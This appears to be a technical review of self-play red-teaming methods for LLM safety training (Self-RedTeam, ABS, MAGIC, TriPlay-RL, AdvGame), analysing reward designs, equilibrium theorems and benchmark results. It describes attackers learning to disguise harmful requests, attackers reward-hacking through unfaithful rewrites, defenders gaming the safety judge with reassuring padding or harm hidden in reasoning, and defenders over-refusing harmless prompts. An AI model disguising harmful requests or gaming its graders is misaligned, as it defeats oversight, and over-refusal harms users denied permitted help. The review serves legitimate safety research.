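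If the algorithm pooled the rewards from both roles, the mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 2, so every failed attack would get an advantage of −1 and the successful one +1. With separate normalization, the attacker's mean is −1.6 and its standard deviation 1.2, so each failed attack gets −0.33 and the successful one gets +3. The attacker's rare success then counts nine times as much as each of its nine nearly identical failures. Likewise, the defender's one mistake gets −3 and each correct refusal +0.33.

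The loss that finally changes the weights is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_{P,t} A_{P,t}^{\text{norm}},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{P,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_{P,t}^{\text{norm}}\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_{P,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability when the model generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Once an encouraged token has become more probable by the factor $1+\epsilon$, making it still more probable brings no further benefit, so a single batch can't push the model very far. The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers both players' tokens. When a developer adds auxiliary SFT, its loss contributes to the same update.

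### Reasoning that the other player cannot see

Before its public move, each player writes a chain of thought that is hidden from the other player and the judge. The attacker can plan how to disguise a request without revealing the plan, and the defender can work out a request's real purpose before answering.

The reasoning tokens get the same reward as the rest of the turn, although no label scores the reasoning directly. Training therefore makes reasoning that tends to precede a winning move more probable, whether or not it is sound. The defender is also not penalised for harmful material in its hidden reasoning as long as its public answer is harmless. A developer who plans to show the reasoning to users would need another check for such material.

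The starting models do not reliably follow the required template, so they have to learn it through the format reward. In the preprint, this took about 25 training steps, after which fewer than 10% of outputs broke the template.

In the preprint's runs with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, self-play caused much less over-refusal with hidden reasoning than without it. Before training, the model answered 98.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts. After self-play, it answered 83.2% with hidden reasoning and 45.2% without it. For the three Qwen models, the differences were less than three points and had no consistent direction. On all four models, the runs with hidden reasoning had lower AlpacaEval 2 scores than those without it.

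### How large the experiments were

Liu and colleagues trained five models from two families. Three are Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The other two are the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and an "abliterated" copy with most of its tendency to refuse removed. They explain that the copy was useful because a model with few safety restrictions can play the attacker more effectively.

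The runs trained all of the model's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, for 200 steps on four H200 GPUs. A self-play run without auxiliary SFT took 2 hours 43 minutes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 2 hours 14 minutes for Qwen2.5 7B. Half of the seeds produce an attacker's turn and all of them produce a defender's turn, so 100 seeds give 150 training samples, compared with 100 in defender-only training.

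In the preprint, the learning rate fell from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $5 \times 10^{-8}$ on a 300-step schedule, and each generated turn was limited to 2,048 tokens. Liu and colleagues report moving from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, batch size, KL coefficient or auxiliary SFT weight. This is encouraging for anyone trying the method on another model, although all five models are small and date from 2024.

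*Learning to Attack and Defend* trains for up to 500 steps and selects the defender's checkpoint at the point where the attacker's reward levels off, rather than after a fixed number of steps. It argues that after this point neither side improves and the defender risks overfitting to a narrow set of attacks. Someone who reruns Self-RedTeam could plot the attacker's reward to see whether 200 steps falls before or after that point. In at least one outside reproduction, *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, xudongwu offers a checkpoint trained to step 200 with the public code but reports no results for it.

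### When the attacker stops doing its job

The attacker can often earn more by changing a seed's intent than by disguising the seed. With both main rewards at 1, a harmful prompt that succeeds earns 2, while a harmless prompt realistically earns at most 0, when the defender refuses it. The revision reward is meant to stop the attacker from turning harmless seeds into harmful requests.

Let $q$ be the chance that the defender gives a harmful answer to a harmful rewrite and otherwise refuses, and let $s$ be the chance that it refuses a harmless one. Keeping a harmless seed harmless earns the attacker $2s - 2 + r_{\text{revision}}$ on average. Turning it harmful earns $4q - 2 - r_{\text{revision}}$. Changing the intent pays whenever

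$$2q - s > r_{\text{revision}}.$$

A revision reward of 1 is too small to deter the attacker from cheating when the defender complies with almost everything, because the left side is then close to 2. The reward is more than enough once the defender complies with only one attack in ten, which brings the left side down to at most 0.2.

This fits the preprint's attacker-only runs, where the defender never improved. The share of faithful rewrites fell to about 50%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker was exploiting unfaithful rewrites to win more often. An attacker that made every rewrite harmful, whether or not the seed was harmful, would score exactly 50%, though other mixtures of errors could produce the same figure.

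Unfaithful rewrites also weaken the protection against blanket refusal. If the attacker made all of its harmless seeds harmful, only the harmless seeds that skip the attacker would stay harmless. These make up a quarter of the defender's prompts, so always refusing would earn an average of 1.5 instead of 1. If no seeds skipped the attacker, no harmless prompts would be left, and always refusing would earn the maximum.

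An attacker may also refuse to attack. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 to 5,000 rewrites per model from checkpoints between steps 100 and 200. The attacker refused in 25.27% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 7.21% with an abliterated copy (one modified to remove refusals before training), and no more than 0.11% with any Qwen model. The abliterated copy's lower rate could simply reflect that modification, though Liu and colleagues say it indicates that training partly corrects the problem. The ordinary Llama defender still became safer, even though it missed about a quarter of the attacks it should have practised on.

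A third problem is that the attacker finds one trick that works and uses it everywhere. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o name the dominant tactic in each of about 250 rewrites per attacker, choosing from 35 families, for two attackers. The one trained against a fixed defender put the request inside a detailed narrative or context 86.3% of the time. The self-play attacker used no family more than 29.8% of the time. Its spread was equivalent to using 4.6 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker.

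Self-play seems to prevent this collapse more than it creates new variety. Liu and colleagues found that the self-play attacker's rewrites were only 4.1% more diverse in meaning than those of the untrained abliterated model. They were much less predictable to the untrained model, with a perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) of 20.00, against 8.62 for the untrained model's own rewrites. Liu and colleagues take this as strong evidence of new strategies, but awkward or confused writing can also raise perplexity, so the classification of tactics is probably the better evidence.

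### When the defender refuses too much

Harmless seeds do not always prevent over-refusal. The preprint's Llama run without hidden reasoning used the usual proportion of them, and its attack success rate on disguised harmful prompts fell to 0.9%. But the model also refused or otherwise failed to answer more than half of the disguised harmless prompts, while still answering 98.8% of XSTest's plain harmless questions. It had apparently learned to treat the disguise itself as the sign of harm, a mistake that the rewritten harmless seeds should have corrected.

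A developer who looks only at total reward could miss this. For example, a defender that refuses every rewritten prompt and handles every plain one correctly would earn 2 on three quarters of the mix and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1.5 out of 2. Tracking benign compliance separately for plain and rewritten prompts would show the problem.

### When the judge is wrong

Judge errors change what the defender learns. If WildGuard labels a harmless rewrite as harmful, the defender earns 2 for refusing it and 0 for answering it helpfully, so it learns to over-refuse. Rewritten harmless prompts are supposed to look dangerous, so this error is particularly likely on the prompts where the training is meant to help most.

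The opposite error is labelling a well-disguised harmful request as harmless. If the harm and refusal rewards are equal, refusing the mislabelled request and giving a harmful answer both earn 0, so the defender has no reason to refuse. Making the harm reward larger than the refusal reward would restore that reason, but it would also make blanket refusal more attractive relative to telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as the values from *MAGIC* showed. The two kinds of error therefore call for different reward settings.

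If the judge fails to detect harm in an answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it. Over time, training does little to reinforce similar prompts, so adversarial training won't find weaknesses that the judge can't detect.

A safety gain could therefore mean that the defender has become better at passing WildGuard's checks without becoming safer. The risk is greater because Liu and colleagues also rely mainly on WildGuard's evaluation suite to measure safety. They replaced WildGuard with Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier, and report that the gains are not specific to the judge used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from quirks of WildGuard. Both classifiers could still miss the same failures, such as harmful content inside an answer that sounds like a refusal, and people would have to read a sample of the exchanges to find them.

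## Shared or separate weights, and what the theory guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about the defender the game would produce if it settled, but even with a perfect judge, training could stop at a poor defender or never settle. Two later papers dispute how much the theorem guarantees, and both argue for giving the attacker and defender separate weights.

### The safety theorem and its proof

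The theorem concerns a simplified game with a single reward, $r(y_A, y_D)$, for the defender's answer $y_D$ to the attacker's prompt $y_A$. An unsafe answer earns −1 and a safe one earns between 0 and 1. A refusal earns exactly 0, because Liu and colleagues treat it as safe but of low quality. The defender maximizes the average reward and the attacker minimizes it:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D}\ V(\pi_A, \pi_D).$$

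Here $V$ is the defender's average reward, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker's and defender's strategies, meaning the probabilities with which they choose prompts and answers. Under Theorem 1, if the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer earns at least 0 on every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
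2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender's average reward to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by changing its strategy, so its current strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would average 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to blanket refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

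Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, and learning in zero-sum games can circle around one without reaching it. In their runs, the defender eventually gave harmless answers to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time. Yet the finished 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, down from 74.2%.

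"Safe" in the theorem also means only that the judge assigns a reward of at least 0. If the judge fails to detect some kind of harm, an equilibrium defender can still produce it. Because a refusal earns 0, a defender that refuses every request also satisfies the guarantee.

The guarantee has a further gap when the defender samples its answers at random, as language models usually do. Suppose it answers a certain prompt excellently 90% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 10% of the time, scoring −1, for an average of 0.8. If the attacker can hold the defender to an average of 0 with other prompts, it has no reason to send this one, so the weakness can survive at equilibrium.

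*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy must be the best possible for each prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. A best strategy never includes an answer that earns less than a refusal, so every answer the defender might give is safe, not just the average one. This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition and applies to an ideal defender, whose strategy doesn't depend on the attacker. The reason to train an attacker is practical, since it may find prompts on which the real defender falls short.

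### Why blanket refusal can be an equilibrium

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem's equilibria include a defender that always refuses. A small version of the game shows why. Each number is the defender's reward, and the attacker's reward is its negative.

| Defender's strategy | Attacker sends harmful prompts | Attacker sends harmless prompts |
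|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse harmful prompts, answer harmless ones | 0 | 1 |
| Answer everything | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts and the defender refuses everything. The attacker gains nothing by switching to harmless prompts, since the defender would refuse those too. The defender can't gain by changing its strategy either, because no strategy earns more than 0 on harmful prompts. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same attacker and the selective defender from the second row also form a Nash equilibrium. Both defenders earn 0, so the reward doesn't favour the selective one, even though only that one is useful.

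The bad equilibrium is fragile, however. If the attacker sent harmless prompts 10% of the time, the selective defender would average 0.1, while the refuser would still average 0. In their formal version, La Malfa and colleagues consider attackers close to a reference strategy that concentrates on prompts where no answer beats refusing. They prove that a small change to the attacker's mix of prompts changes the defender's best reward only slightly. Even a slight gain from answering would break the equilibrium, so they also have to assume there is no gain.

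Under the stricter equilibrium in *MAGIC*, the defender must respond optimally to harmless prompts as well, so it cannot refuse everything if a good answer to a harmless prompt gets a higher reward than a refusal.

The reward Self-RedTeam uses in training also rules out an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. In the earlier reward table, a refusal earns the defender 2 on a harmful prompt but 0 on a harmless one. An attacker facing a defender that refuses everything would do better by sending harmless prompts, and the defender would then do better by answering them. The objection therefore holds for the theorem, where every refusal earns 0, but not for the reward used in training, as long as harmless prompts remain in the game.

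The theorem can be carried over to that reward, provided that every harmful answer earns less than 0 and every refusal earns at least 0. In Self-RedTeam's formulas, this requires the harm reward to be larger than the refusal reward. If they are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless earns 0, the same as a refusal, so the proof can't rule out the harmful answer. The reward sizes in *MAGIC* satisfy the condition.

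### Treating the extra rewards as constraints

The ICML version of the Self-RedTeam paper offers a partial reply in an appendix on the theorem's scope. Liu and colleagues propose treating the extra rewards as limits on the strategies each player may use. The attacker must follow the required format and remain able to write harmless prompts. The defender must follow its own format and not refuse harmless prompts. Blanket refusal breaks the last rule, so it can't be an equilibrium of the constrained game.

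This constraint solves the problem by forbidding the bad strategy in advance. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem applies unchanged, but the third step of its proof switches to a defender that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids. Two small changes repair the proof. The third step must instead switch to a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, so the theorem needs the stronger assumption that such a defender exists. The attacker in the second step, which sends the same prompt whatever its seed, may also break the rules, so the proof has to treat harmful and harmless seeds separately.

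In practice, nobody can impose such constraints exactly on a neural network, so training uses penalties instead. As the penalties grow without limit, the game approaches the constrained one, and large finite penalties leave a bounded error. Liu and colleagues identify these penalties with the format and revision rewards. Neither reward penalizes the defender for refusing a harmless prompt. That penalty comes from the refusal reward, which is already part of the main game. Discouraging blanket refusal therefore depends on the refusal reward and the supply of harmless prompts.

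They also take the near-perfect harmlessness rate during training as a sign that the penalties are strong enough. A defender that refused everything would score just as well, so compliance with harmless prompts is the better check. On WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance fell from 99.2% before training to 96.9% after, and the abliterated Llama model's fell from 99.2% to 80.6%. The rewards prevented blanket refusal in both models, but the Llama model still refused many harmless prompts.

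### What happens when one update moves both players

The second objection from La Malfa and colleagues concerns the shared weights, since an update meant for the attacker also changes the defender, and the reverse. They write the combined gradient, which is the direction in which a training step moves the weights $\theta$, as

$$g_D + g_A = \mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A,y_D)\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_D|y_A) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_A)\right)\right].$$

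When an answer earns the defender a positive reward, the first term, $g_D$, makes that answer more probable, and the second, $g_A$, makes the prompt that preceded it less probable. When an attack succeeds, the signs reverse, so $g_A$ makes the attack more probable and $g_D$ makes the failed answer less probable. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these two updates conflict in the same weights and that the model ends up in a "stagnant middle ground", consistent with itself but weak in both roles.

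They support the argument with a first-order expansion, an approximation that holds for small steps. If $J_A$ and $J_D$ are the attacker's and defender's expected rewards, a defender-only step of size $\eta$ gives

$$J_A(\theta + \eta \nabla J_D) = J_A(\theta) + \eta\langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D\rangle + O(\eta^2).$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product $\langle \nabla J_A, \nabla J_D\rangle$ is positive. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that in this case, improving the defender also raises the attacker's reward.

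There is a problem with the definitions. The game is zero-sum and both roles use the same weights, so $J_A$ is exactly $-J_D$. The two full gradients would then always oppose each other and their sum would be zero. The combined formula makes sense only if each role's gradient covers that role's own turn, which is how Self-RedTeam computes it. With that reading, the defender's step changes the attacker's expected reward by

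$$-\eta\|g_D\|^2 + \eta\langle g_A, g_D\rangle.$$

The first part is the ordinary effect of facing a better defender, and it would also occur with separate weights. Only the second part comes from sharing weights, and the algebra doesn't determine whether it is positive, negative or close to zero.

When both roles update at once and each is measured against an opponent frozen at its old weights, the attacker's reward rises, to first order, by $\eta(\|g_A\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle)$ and the defender's by $\eta(\|g_D\|^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle)$. If both gradients have length 1, each role improves at 70% of the rate it would have with separate weights when the inner product is −0.3, and at 130% when it is +0.3. Sharing stops a role from improving only if the inner product is negative and at least as large in magnitude as the squared length of that role's own gradient. La Malfa and colleagues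 assert that shared weights lead to conflicting gradients, as does *MAGIC*, but neither reports measuring the inner product.

The derivation also omits the seed and the role instructions, supposedly without loss of generality. But the instructions are what allow one network to act as two players. A model can learn to write a deceptive prompt when told to attack and to refuse the same prompt when told to answer it, much as a chat model can write an essay and then criticize it. Whether the two skills interfere depends on how much they use the same weights in the same way. An attacker with its own weights also learns by making failed attacks less probable, so that effect isn't specific to shared weights. The argument therefore shows that interference is possible, but not that a collapse will follow.

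The training curves of Liu and colleagues look more like continuing adaptation than stagnation. In three runs, the defender did poorly against the attacker at first, then improved steadily as attack success fell, and the attacks stayed varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate throughout. Falling attack success is ambiguous, though, because it could mean that the defender got stronger or that the attacker got weaker.

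One result hints at interference between the two roles. Before training, the abliterated Llama model responded safely to only 1.4% of the toxic requests in the OR-Bench benchmark, but during training it sometimes refused to write attacks. The refusals it learned as a defender may have spread to its role as an attacker, though the 1.4% figure and the later refusals come from different prompts.

### A separate adapter for each role

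La Malfa and colleagues propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS) to remove the interference. The base model stays frozen, and each role gets its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. Where the base model has a weight matrix $W$, the attacker uses $W + \Delta_A$ and the defender uses $W + \Delta_D$. Each $\Delta$ is the product of two thin matrices whose shorter dimension is called the rank. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix with 4 million weights, a rank-16 adapter has only 64,000.

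The attacker's rewards update only $\Delta_A$ and the defender's only $\Delta_D$, so the players affect each other only through the prompts and answers they exchange. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's role instructions, the WildGuard judge and the REINFORCE++ algorithm. It places adapters of rank 16 or 32 throughout the attention and feed-forward layers and trains them for 100 to 200 steps.

The largest adapter adds 250 million weights to the 14-billion-parameter model, or about 1.8%. Training only the adapter saves memory, but apparently not time. A step with the 7-billion-parameter model and rank 16 took 82 to 90 seconds on three H200 GPUs. Self-RedTeam updated all the weights of a model of that size, without auxiliary SFT, and averaged about 40 seconds a step on four H200s over 200 steps.

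La Malfa and colleagues compared the resulting defenders with the original Qwen2.5 models and with versions of those models trained with Self-RedTeam. The attack success rates below are for disguised harmful prompts, and the reasoning score is the average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Size | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | XSTest benign compliance | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
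| 3B | None | 94.9% | 24.1% | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| 3B | Self-RedTeam | 88.5% | 15.6% | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| 3B | ABS | 72.1% | 8.8% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| 7B | None | 89.7% | 23.4% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 7B | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 15.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| 7B | ABS | 75.6% | 15.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| 14B | None | 84.5% | 11.9% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
| 14B | Self-RedTeam | 66.1% | 5.6% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| 14B | ABS | 70.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

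ABS is clearly safer at 3B, about equal at 7B and slightly less safe at 14B on these two tests. If sharing weights did badly weaken the attacker, this apparently harmed the larger models' defence less. Larger networks may have more capacity to keep the roles separate, which would help explain the result, but three sizes can't establish a trend.

The paper's claim that ABS improves compliance at 7B is based on a second table, which lists a score of 91.5% on XSTest's harmless questions. The main table lists 88.4% for those questions and 91.5% for XSTest's harmful questions, so the second table's figure may be a copying error.

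Scores for the baseline, Self-RedTeam, also vary widely between papers. For its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, La Malfa and colleagues report an attack success rate of 72.6%, *MAGIC* reports 44.2%, and Liu and colleagues report 48.9% as their own result. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, La Malfa and colleagues report a safe-response rate of 37.1%, while Liu and colleagues report 97.9%. Their scores for the untrained model differ almost as widely, at 47.0% and 92.0%, so the evaluation settings must account for much of the gap. Comparisons between scores from different papers therefore mean little here.

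### Reasoning scores and failed runs

ABS scored better than Self-RedTeam on reasoning at the two smaller model sizes. More than half of Self-RedTeam's decline comes from one benchmark of common-sense questions, where the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 69.9% to 50.3% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 86% to 75%. ABS left both scores almost unchanged. Each benchmark used only 300 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance, but these two drops are much larger.

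At 14B, the ABS model's scores matched the untrained model's to the last reported digit on all five benchmarks. This is surprising because the model's safety behaviour had changed. The adapter may not have been active during the test, which is worth checking before relying on the result.

La Malfa and colleagues also state that ABS preserves instruction following. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, reading and science questions, but do not include IFEval or AlpacaEval 2, so they provide no direct evidence about instruction following or chat quality.

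Some ABS runs collapsed, typically producing strings of exclamation marks. At 7B with rank 32, the model complied with 90.4% of XSTest's harmless questions at step 50 but only 3.2% at step 100, and its measured attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 100%. If the step-100 checkpoint was writing nonsense, as the collapsed runs usually did, the 100% reflects a scoring failure more than real harm. The published comparison uses rank 32 at step 100 for 3B, rank 16 at step 100 for 7B, and rank 32 at step 125 for 14B. Choosing the checkpoint separately for each size could make ABS look somewhat more dependable than it is.

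### Testing the attackers against other defenders

Cross-play, which pits players from separate training runs against each other, more directly tests the claim that shared weights weaken the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues gave each attacker 100 harmful requests to disguise and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the defender provided substantive harmful help.

| Attacker | Defender | Attack success, 3B | Attack success, 7B |
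|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Untrained Qwen | 18% | 9% |
| ABS | Untrained Qwen | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | ABS | 6% | 6% |
| ABS | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence for separate adapters, because the defender is the same in both. The gaps of 17 and 15 points are probably too large to be due to chance. The last two rows are harder to interpret because both the attacker and the defender change. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the shared-weight defender is much more permissive, but stronger ABS attackers would explain those rows equally well.

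According to GPT-5.4's analysis, Self-RedTeam's 3-billion-parameter attacker often gave advice on improving a prompt instead of writing one, while the 7-billion-parameter attacker usually wrote a coherent prompt but disguised it poorly. ABS's attacks were much longer, averaging 233 tokens at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for Self-RedTeam.

None of this isolates the effect of sharing weights, because ABS also trains far fewer weights and uses higher learning rates, $10^{-6}$ for the attacker and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for the defender, where Self-RedTeam started at $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Isolating it would require a comparison with a single adapter that plays both roles under otherwise identical settings. A comparison with an untrained attacker would also show whether Self-RedTeam's training weakened its attackers or just improved them less.

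### Two full models

*MAGIC* gives each role its own model and trains all the weights of both, using four GPUs per role. It alternates between training the defender for 15 steps against a fixed attacker and training the attacker for 15 steps against a fixed defender, whereas Self-RedTeam updates both players together.

The attacker first goes through SFT on prompts rewritten in 20 different styles, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without this training, Llama often refused to write attacks. The defender gets no auxiliary SFT, KL penalty or hidden chain of thought. The researchers dropped the hidden chain of thought after finding that the required format lowered general capability.

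The table gives the paper's own measurements. The IFEval column is the loose prompt-level score, and the last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | XSTest benign compliance | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 70.1% | 94.0% | 74.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 90.4% | 72.8% | 34.3% |
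| Qwen2.5 7B | MAGIC | 19.8% | 94.5% | 74.5% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 58.3% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Self-RedTeam | 40.2% | 92.4% | 79.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MAGIC | 7.6% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 65.9% | 90.8% | 73.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 21.4% | 94.9% | 69.3% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MAGIC | 14.7% | 93.2% | 76.2% | 24.1% |

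MAGIC has the lowest attack success rate for every model. For the Qwen models, this test favours MAGIC because the judge, Qwen3Guard, also supplied its training rewards, while Self-RedTeam trained with WildGuard. But MAGIC was also safer in a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. An attack that searches for harmful strings of text succeeded 11.3% of the time against MAGIC, compared with 22.5% for Self-RedTeam and 43.9% for the untrained model. The safety gain is therefore probably real, but it could come from the prepared attacker, the different judge or the different training algorithm as easily as from separate weights.

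The paper's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, don't settle this because none of them shares weights between the roles. They show that preparing the attacker and letting it keep learning affect more than safety. When the prepared attacker was frozen, the 7-billion-parameter defender's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 23.5% and its XSTest compliance to 81.2%. With an unprepared attacker that kept learning, they were 28.2% and 88.8%. Attacks succeeded less often against these two defenders (12.7% and 8.0%) than against the one trained with the full method (19.8%). The full method may therefore have preserved more of the model's other abilities partly because it changed the model's behaviour less.

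The 14-billion-parameter results are also evidence against the idea that separate weights protect general capability. MMLU stayed at about 80%, but MAGIC's defender lost seven points on AlpacaEval 2 and more than four on GPQA. In the same evaluation, Self-RedTeam's version, which shared weights between the roles and received auxiliary SFT, gained more than four points on AlpacaEval 2.

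## Rewarding useful answers as well as refusals

Giving each role its own weights doesn't change the defender's reward for a particular answer, so a curt refusal of a harmful prompt can still score higher than a safe and informative reply, as it does in Self-RedTeam. Several groups have changed the reward or added another model to the training to reward the defender for helping where it safely can.

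### Ranking guidance above refusal

The most direct change is to grade a bare refusal below a safe, useful answer. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defender −1 for an answer that carries a safety risk, 0 for a bare refusal and +1 for a safe answer with useful guidance. If someone asks how to secretly read a partner's messages, a reply about trust and counselling earns more than a refusal.

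The size of the penalty determines how much risk the defender should take. An attempt at guidance that has probability $u$ of being unsafe earns $1 - 2u$ on average, which is more than a refusal earns whenever $u$ is below one half. Under these rewards, the defender should try to help even if 40% of its attempts would be harmful. A penalty of −3 would lower the threshold to one quarter.

A judge that detects only harm and refusal can't apply this scale, because it would give an evasive answer and a useful one the same labels. Tan and colleagues therefore train a third model, the evaluator, to sort answers into the three classes. Several existing models vote on whether each answer is safe, others vote on whether it is useful, and the evaluator learns from the majority labels. Training updates the attacker, the defender and the evaluator in turn, so the evaluator keeps learning from answers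 to the latest attacks.

The evaluator's accuracy depends heavily on its size. On 3,000 labelled answers, training raised accuracy from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter evaluator, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion-parameter evaluator, and from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter evaluator. All three roles start from the same base model, so the smallest defender presumably learned from an evaluator that mislabelled 44% of these answers even after training.

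The attacker starts from 200 HarmBench requests and nine techniques for disguising them. It earns reward for succeeding against several defenders, not just its training partner, and a diversity penalty lowers its reward when an attack resembles earlier successful ones. Without the diversity penalty and the alternating training, the attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against a weak Nemotron model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With both, it succeeded 85.4% of the time against the Nemotron model and 6.6% against Llama.

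After ten iterations, the success rate of attacks on the Qwen3 14B defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Tan and colleagues compare their defenders with other, untrained models, not with rival training methods, so these figures don't show whether the third role improves on Self-RedTeam.

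The defender's general capability changed little. Across three model sizes and four benchmarks (GPQA, IFEval, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the coding test LiveCodeBench), scores changed by between −2.2 and +2.6 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward for useful answers protected these skills, but they didn't test that explanation, because their ablations change only the attacker's training.

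The reward's main expected benefit is also untested. Every seed in the game is harmful, so the defender never trains on harmless requests, and the safety results measure attack success but not over-refusal. A defender could learn to answer dangerous questions with helpful warnings and still lecture someone who asks how to kill a Python process.

### Comparing two answers instead of scoring one

AdvGame, the method that Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe, puts harmless seeds back into the game. The defender should answer a harmless request directly and "deflect" a harmful one, which means offering safe information on a nearby subject. The attacker and defender are separate models, and both train at once. For each seed, a training step runs as follows:

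1. The attacker writes two prompts, and a judge checks whether each keeps the seed's meaning.
2. The defender writes two answers to each faithful prompt.
3. The judge picks the better answer in each pair. For a harmless seed this is the more compliant answer, and for a harmful seed the better deflection.
4. The judge compares the winning answers to the two prompts and so picks the better attack. For a harmful seed the attacker wants compliance, and for a harmless seed it wants deflection.

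A faithful prompt always beats an unfaithful one, and the attacker learns nothing from a seed if both of its prompts are unfaithful.

The attacker's goal in the last step makes AdvGame non-zero-sum. The attacker has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or the reverse. Paulus and colleagues argue that reversing the defender's preferences instead would make the task too easy, because the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

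DPO then trains the model on the winning and losing answers. Its loss has the same form as SPIN's, but the model wrote both answers, and the loss compares it with the fixed starting model instead of the previous checkpoint. The loss also shares the weakness of SPIN's, because it can fall while the winning answer becomes less probable.

In theory, the KL penalty gives this game a single equilibrium. For a prompt $x$ that the attacker wrote from a seed $s$ of class $c$ (harmful or harmless), the ideal defender satisfies

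$$\pi^*(y|c,s,x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $R_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the reward that the judge's preferences imply. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Paulus and colleagues use, a reward advantage of 0.2 makes one answer about 7.4 times more probable relative to another than it was at the start. But this ideal defender knows whether the seed was harmful, whereas the real one sees only the prompt and has to guess.

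#### Why a comparison may be harder to exploit

Suppose a useful answer deserves 7 out of 10 and an empty one deserves 4, but the defender learns to pad the empty answer with reassuring phrases that raise its score. When the judge scores answers one at a time, the phrases add 4 points, so the padded answer gets 8 and beats the useful one. When the judge sees both answers together, the lack of content is easier to spot. If the phrases now add only 1 point, the useful answer wins by 7 to 5. Padding works only if it adds more than the three-point difference in quality.

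The example assumes that seeing both answers makes the judge less likely to favour reassuring phrases. A judge that still favours them when comparing answers side by side would reward them just as before.

An ablation on Qwen2.5 7B supports the assumption. Paulus and colleagues had the judge score the two answers separately and treated the higher-scoring one as the winner, so the only change was whether the judge saw them together. With separate scoring, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, and the score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard fell from 61.3 to 56.3. The separately scored run showed higher rewards during training, although each run's rewards came from its own judge.

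#### Results on Qwen and Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain WildJailbreak requests, with judges of 32 and 70 billion parameters. They used an abliterated Llama as the attacker for the Llama defender. For the Self-RedTeam baseline, they used the published Qwen checkpoint and trained a Llama version with the public code. GPT-4o judged harm in the finished models. Attack success and compliance in the table are percentages on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts. IFBench, like IFEval, uses instructions that a program can check.

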